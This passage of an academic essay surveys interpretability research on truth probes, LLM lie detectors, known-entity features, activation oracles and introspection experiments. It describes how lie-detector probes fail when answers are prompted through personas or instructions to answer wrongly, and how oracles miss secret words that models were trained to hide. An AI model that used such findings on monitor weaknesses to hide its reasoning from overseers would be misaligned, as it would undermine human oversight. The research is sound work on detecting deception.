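To look for directions that differ in how many domains they work in, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations. The first direction they found by training on all domains together had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the domain. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they could still find others that worked well in one domain and near chance elsewhere. When they erased the information that predicts one type of truth, probes for the other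 types still worked in their own domains, but many stopped transferring to some of the other domains.

Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. On average, the specific directions raised the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. These effects are small and rarely enough to change an answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly on these factual questions because it mixed facts with sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did even worse. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the general direction looks more like a mixture than a single representation the model uses whenever truth is at issue.

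### Truth and the answer that the prompt calls for

In most training data, the true answer is also the answer the prompt calls for, so a probe can learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should tell a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and give a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on allies cannot separate the true answer from the one the prompt calls for, because the two labels are the same. They are opposites when the model answers a rival, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1. If the probe scores near 0 for truth, it scores near 1 for the answer the prompt calls for, and the model may still represent the truth. Adding labelled rival cases to the training set allowed a linear probe to recover the truth. However, the prompt stated the secret number, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of it.

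In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, covering eight probes from earlier research. They gave three models fifteen personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. For each question, they also collected the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. At first, every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. They then put both answers after the same persona prompt.

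They also built a test around following instructions. The model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to choose between "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, and its last row shows the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

| Training data for the probe | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Brackets test |
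|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the brackets test. The eighth reached 0.956 but ranked answers the wrong way round on several other tests. So these probes respond strongly to whether an answer complies with an instruction. Some still did well on the personas, which suggests that they also pick up something closer to truth when truth and the instruction conflict less directly.

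The researchers trained the new probe partly on yes/no questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly, and they labelled both answers by whether they were correct. As they say, its perfect score on the brackets test is therefore unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence, because the probe learned from cities, translations and chemical symbols, yet separated truth from falsehood in the answers of astrologers and conspiracy theorists, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all three models. However, AUROC doesn't show whether one threshold would have worked for every persona.

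This study also shows that a probe's results depend heavily on how truth is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues label a correct answer as true even when it follows an instruction to answer wrongly. Ying and colleagues label a correct statement as a lie in the set that began with an instruction to pretend. These situations are nearly the same but have opposite labels, so a probe that did well on one set would probably do badly on the other. The first labelling suits a truth probe better, since someone who plays a liar and says that Paris is in France has still said something true.

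Perfect transfer can also be misleading. For each of three subjects (geography, science and history, with twelve facts each), Nyoma (2026, *Rift*) trained a probe to distinguish honest answers from lies, then tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But every lie followed the same prompt about playing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned this difference in surface structure.

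The steering results support the same conclusion. When Nyoma added the direction that separates lies from honest answers, the model produced text in the style of fiction, such as answering "Snowfall" to a question about Everest, and never a plausible lie. With a different method, probes averaged 0.873 when they were trained on one way of asking for lies and tested on another within the same model. The probes therefore found something that extends beyond one template, though it is less general than the perfect scores suggest.

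Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to make such problems visible. A researcher first estimates a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could predict from the whole input. The probe's result is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the ceiling is 1, a score of 0.95 covers 90% of the available range when the floor is 0.5, but only half of it when the floor is 0.9. In Nyoma's transfer between subjects, the words of the prompt would already give a floor of 1, so the probe's score could not show anything about lying.

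### One representation, several, or a spectrum

If a model had a single representation of truth, a probe trained on a few well-chosen domains should work in other domains too, and erasing that representation should make truth probes fail in every domain. If the model had a separate representation for each domain, transfer should fail except between very similar tasks, and a probe trained on several domains together should work only in those domains. The spectrum hypothesis predicts partial transfer. It also predicts that erasing the general directions should leave domain-specific ones behind, and that erasing the directions found in one domain should damage transfer to some domains more than others.

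The strict version of the first view doesn't easily explain the directions that remained after Ying and colleagues removed the shared ones. Transfer between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and from chemical symbols to astrologers, is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the second. Failed transfer, as in the mathematics datasets, doesn't decide between the two views, because a probe can miss a shared feature.

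This leaves the spectrum hypothesis as the best fit, but it is also the easiest to fit, because almost any table of transfer scores will contain some pairs that work and some that don't. Evidence against it would be a finding that no joint probe works, or that nothing domain-specific remains after erasure. To their credit, Ying and colleagues looked for both, so the hypothesis could have failed. Still, the evidence for fully general directions rests partly on a joint probe with no domain held out, and the domain-specific directions could reflect quirks of each dataset, since a language model wrote most of the statements. The evidence is stronger for directions shared by only some domains. When the researchers estimated how widely the domains share directions, most of the weight went to directions common to between three and six domains.

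The most useful next experiment would test a probe on a whole kind of case that was left out of its training. A good candidate is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on instructions to answer incorrectly, which could be tested on sycophantic answers and on arithmetic with its weights and threshold unchanged. If it worked on both, the evidence for one representation of truth would be much stronger.

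### Whether people set a uniform standard

People don't judge truth uniformly either. Someone may say it's true that Peter Pan can fly and, a moment later, that nobody can fly without a machine. If a bridge is 1,970 metres long, a driver will accept that it is two kilometres long, but a surveyor may not. Bao and colleagues draw some of the same distinctions for models, such as between truth about the world and truth according to a text, which may be fictional.

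Much of this variation disappears once the question is precise. Most people will agree about Peter Pan if they are told whether to answer within the story. The datasets often don't specify this. Ying and colleagues count "Peter Pan can fly" as true, while von Klinski and colleagues count a *Star Trek* character's claims as false when they contradict what the ordinary assistant says. Each choice is reasonable, but a probe that does well on one dataset and badly on the other may have been tested on two different questions. The new probe did worst on fictional personas.

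People also make mistakes about what is true without misunderstanding truth. Someone who can't divide 52 by 4 still knows what it would mean for 13 to be the right answer, so a model shouldn't fail the test because it can't do the arithmetic. Sharing a popular misconception is a similar mistake. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes pick up an overlap between truth and popular belief, since models learn from human text. Von Klinski and colleagues can't separate truth from popular belief, because they kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. A better test would use facts that the model knows and most people get wrong.

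People agree closely enough on some points about truth that we can require a probe to respect them. Anyone who understands "true" will accept that a statement and its negation can't both be true, at least outside borderline cases, and won't think the Earth has become flat because someone has ordered them to say so. A truth probe that gets statements containing "not" backwards, or prefers "[11]" to "(13)" because of the brackets, fails a standard that people ordinarily meet.

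## Whether the model recognises anything or only the probe does

A short argument shows that no feature recognises a bridge, however reliably it responds to bridges:

1. Recognition is something a whole thinker does, such as a person or an animal.
2. When a feature becomes active, something happens in one part of a system.
3. So the feature does not recognise anything.

The argument seems right, but it also applies to brains. The neuron that responded to Halle Berry didn't recognise her, though the patient may have. A whole can do things that none of its parts can, so the argument leaves open whether the model recognises bridges. If it does, "the feature recognises the bridge" is harmless shorthand for saying that the feature contributes to that recognition. A probe isn't part of the model, which would work the same way without it.

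It is harder to say what the whole model does. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors every morning. Each panel leaves notes for the next, and the jury returns one verdict, though no juror grasped the whole case. Brains also do many things at once, but we can usually treat a person as a unit, because someone who can explain a thing can usually predict and control it too. A model can more easily have one of these abilities without the others. Queloz and Beckmann write mainly about understanding, but add that the same problem affects claims about what a model believes, intends or knows. It presumably affects recognition too, which is a reason to test separately for each thing that recognition involves.

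Nobody knows whether models have minds, but we can still ask whether a model performs the function that recognition performs in a person. Someone might object that only minds recognise things. Chalmers answers a similar objection about beliefs and desires by loosening the terms, so that a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, whether or not it has a mind.

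### Earlier encounters

Token-recognition requires an earlier encounter with the same thing. A language model could have encountered it in training, which changed the model's weights, or earlier in the prompt, in which case its attention layers can still use activations from that passage.

An encounter in training need not leave any record of when it happened. Chalmers separates dispositional states, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Training would leave a model with a disposition to respond to a name in a certain way. The lack of a record doesn't rule out recognition, since the man on the bus was sure he had seen the passenger before but couldn't remember where.

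Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that seem to separate the familiar from the unfamiliar. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about something right, it counted as known, and if the model got them all wrong, it counted as unknown. The researchers left out everything in between. They then scored each SAE feature by

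s = (share of known things on which it is active) − (share of unknown things on which it is active).

They calculated this score for each of the four kinds of thing and ranked each feature by its lowest score. A feature with scores of 0.9 for players, films and songs but 0.1 for cities would rank below one with 0.5 for all four. To find the best feature for unknown things, they reversed the sign of the score and ranked the features separately.

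In the smaller model, the best "known" feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" feature was also active more often than the "known" feature on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

These features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown things. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that nothing in the model could write to that feature's direction, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also weakened attention to a name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts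 about it. The effects on refusal were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "known" feature is active on both LeBron James and San Francisco, so at best it indicates that something is familiar, not what it is. Even that reading is uncertain, because the labels depend on which facts the model could recall. A name that appeared often in training, but about which the model learned nothing, would be labelled unknown, so this experiment couldn't have detected familiarity without knowledge. Researchers would need a model with searchable training data to test for it. They could then compare names that never appear in the data with names that appear often but about which the model can recall nothing.

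The examples are also little evidence that these features respond to a thing under a new description, because the researchers prompted the models with names. One example even suggests that they don't, because the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", although most readers who follow basketball would see a typing error and know who was meant.

### Use by many tasks

Someone who recognises a friend can greet her, ask about her job or tell someone else that she is there. In neuroscience, global workspace theory explains this flexibility by proposing that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

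They began by asking how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

which describes how much the final layer's activations, at the same token or later ones, change when the activation h_ℓ changes slightly. They averaged over 1,000 prompts so that the result would not depend on any one context. Combining J_ℓ with the weights that turn final activations into words gives a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. An activation that lies far along the "spider" direction makes the model more disposed to write "spider", now or later.

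Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The "spider" direction was strongly present in its middle layers, although "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. If the two directions were perpendicular and the activation measured 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant", the swap would change these to 0 and 3. After the swap, the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

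The spider example comes close to recognition under a description. The model had to identify the animal from its description, and changing the direction for that animal changed the model's answer.

The model can also use the same direction in several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" made it give China's capital, language and continent in answer to three prompts about France. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction before the swap, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

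The swap did not affect every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages without stating their language. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was present in every task, but only some tasks depended on it. There is no single answer to whether the model takes the passage to be French after the swap.

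The most important result for probes comes from another set of 90 prompts. For each unstated concept, such as China, the researchers built a probe by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept through different cues, then subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split each probe's direction into a part they could build from a few word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, falling to 6% when the researchers kept the word directions at their original values. A probe can therefore detect a concept from varied cues even though most of its direction has little effect on the model's reasoning.

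The method has a built-in bias. It finds directions by their effect on what the model writes, so we would expect them to have some connection with verbal report. It also finds directions only for single tokens, so the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" has none of its own unless researchers extend the method. But neither limitation explains why the directions also affect unspoken steps such as the spider.

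### A reader that misses what a probe finds

A model's later layers learn to extract information from its earlier activations. A probe also extracts information from those activations, but either may miss what the other finds. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, show how this can happen with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

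They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play a game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and could give hints but not say it. Then they trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked each oracle to name the hidden words. One might expect an oracle that had trained on the "leaf" copy to be especially good at finding "leaf". For copies that had trained only on the hinting game, the results were:

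| Activations the oracle had trained on | Named the hidden word exactly | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy that hid a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy that hid the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles had become worse at detecting particular words. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

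Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations, and these identified the hidden word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. Undoing the oracle's special training in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word the most. So an oracle's activations could contain information that a probe could read but the oracle did not use in its answer.

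Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the probes they trained directly on the copies' activations may have learned to tell the copies apart, because the training and test data included activations from the same copies. Each copy hid one word, so identifying the copy would be enough to get the word right. The probes inside the oracles could have a similar weakness. But if they do, they are another example of probes that succeed without detecting what they are said to detect.

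### Awareness

A person who recognises someone can usually say so, but the known-entity features are only weakly connected to a model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model, "Are you sure you know" a given player or song, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the features moved its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities.

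Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models can report what is in their activations. He made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added one of the vectors, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

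Steering alone makes a model talk about the injected concept. If a researcher steers a model towards "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the answer "love" may reflect only this effect. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought matters because answering "yes" seems to require a further step. Lindsey takes this as indirect evidence that the model represents that it has the thought, and acknowledges that he has no direct evidence.

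Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injection in up to 54% of its usable answers, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, the models sometimes name the right concept because steering makes them more likely to output the injected word.

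In another experiment that supports this, they inserted the concept's name into the model's earlier reply, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. This improved Qwen's identification of the concept by up to 18 percentage points but its detection of the injection by only up to 11, which suggests that the two depend on different mechanisms. Detection was unreliable even at one of the settings where it worked best. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, the model with the injected concept also said yes in 16% of its coherent answers.

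Other results suggest that models have some access to the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model almost always denied noticing anything. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept had been injected, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification of nine equally common concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that this experiment doesn't clearly separate identifying a concept from merely becoming more likely to say it.

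Gurnee and colleagues partly answer that objection. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the word. Without an injection, its most likely word was "elephant". When they had injected "lightning" while the model read the question, it filled in "lightning", but the word was not likely elsewhere in the reply. A general tendency to talk about lightning would have made the word likely there too. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the injection.

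*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions what that detection involves. The model may represent its own state, or it may just register an irregularity and report it, much as a reader can notice that a sentence sounds odd without thinking about their own mind. The existing experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Injecting a vector also doesn't give the model anything to recognise, so these experiments test recognition only indirectly. Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words comes closer to testing it. He put an out-of-place "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and when he asked about it, the model said it had been an accident. When he had also injected the "bread" vector into its activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement about the earlier word therefore depended on its activations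 from that time. Researchers could adapt this design by describing something the model had read about earlier, asking whether it had come up before, and altering the activations from the first mention.

A model could fail such tests and still recognise things. Russell's horse recognises its stable without reporting anything, and the Spanish passages suggest that information a model uses in one task may be unavailable to it in another.

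### Whose label and whose threshold

The researcher chooses a probe's label, training texts and threshold, and the names of an SAE's features also come from outside the model. Renaming a "bridge" feature "large structures" would change nothing in the model, but some of the feature's responses that had counted as errors would now count as correct.

People also learn labels from others, so the origin of a probe's standard doesn't disqualify it. A child learns what "bridge" means from adults but later applies the word without them and can notice her own mistakes. A model would need standards of its own in a similar sense, so that what counts as a match affects what it does next.

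The known-entity features partly meet this condition. Ferrando and colleagues set the threshold for a known entity at two correct facts, and someone else might have chosen five. But the facts were the model's own answers, and whether the chat model refuses depends partly on the direction. They found the features with SAEs trained on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and they suggest that later training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, later training gave the feature a role in avoiding invented answers, which is some of the evidence that the functional account of error requires.

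There is also evidence that a model can have its own threshold. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input numbers with a mixture of two countries, A and B:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from B to A as α rose. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other at a value of α that nobody had chosen. The researchers found this switch without using their word directions. No ordinary text contains a word that is half France and half China, so the result shows only that the model can classify a borderline case by a boundary of its own, which may not be where a person would put it.

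### An old acquaintance under a new description

Suppose a person lived next door to Ruth, a retired captain who steered the night ferry to the islands and now keeps bees. Several letters about Ruth, by name, appear earlier in a model's prompt. Ruth is invented, so the model can't have learned about her in training. A researcher trained a probe on the model's activations to separate passages that name Ruth from passages about other people.

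All three now receive a new sentence: "The woman who used to take the night boat out to the islands has won a prize for her honey." In a second sentence, used for comparison, her sister, who kept the lighthouse and also has bees, has won a prize for candles. Neither sentence contains a name.

| | Recognising Ruth | Missing Ruth | Mistaking the sister for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Realises that Ruth has won a prize for her honey | Takes the sentence to be about a stranger | Congratulates Ruth on the candles |
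| Model | Says that Ruth has won a prize for her honey | Says that nothing suggests Ruth has won a prize | Says that Ruth has won a prize for her candles |
| Probe | Scores the honey sentence above the threshold | Scores the honey sentence below the threshold | Scores the candle sentence above the threshold |

When the person recognises her, she learns something more about Ruth. She can phone Ruth, or remember the honey when she needs a present. If she mistakes Ruth's sister for Ruth, her thought is still about Ruth, which is why it is wrong, and a phone call would correct it.

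One correct answer from the model would be weak evidence of recognition. It could have linked "honey" with "bees" without connecting the two descriptions of the captain, so it also has to get the candle sentence right. It should be able to use the new fact in other tasks too, such as writing Ruth a card or listing the facts about her from the letters and the news. If it says that Ruth won the prize but then writes a story in which she and the prizewinner are strangers, we would have to specify which tasks the recognition extends to. The model's mistakes are about Ruth to the extent that it is using what it learned from the letters about her.

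The probe's results depend on the researcher's choices. Suppose it gives the honey sentence 4.6 and the candle sentence 4.3. With a threshold of 4, the probe wrongly classifies the sister as Ruth. Raising the threshold to 4.5 corrects the error without changing the probe's weights or the model. If the researcher had labelled the probe "people who keep bees", accepting both sentences would have been correct. The probe also makes no use of the news about the honey. It only outputs a number, and the researcher draws any conclusion about Ruth.

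The model and the probe can also give different results. The model may answer every question correctly while the probe misses the honey sentence, perhaps because the probe learned to detect Ruth's name. Or the probe may pick out the honey sentence while the model replies that it has no news of Ruth, like the oracle that failed to name a word its activations contained. In that case the activations carry information about Ruth, but the model has not recognised her in its answer.
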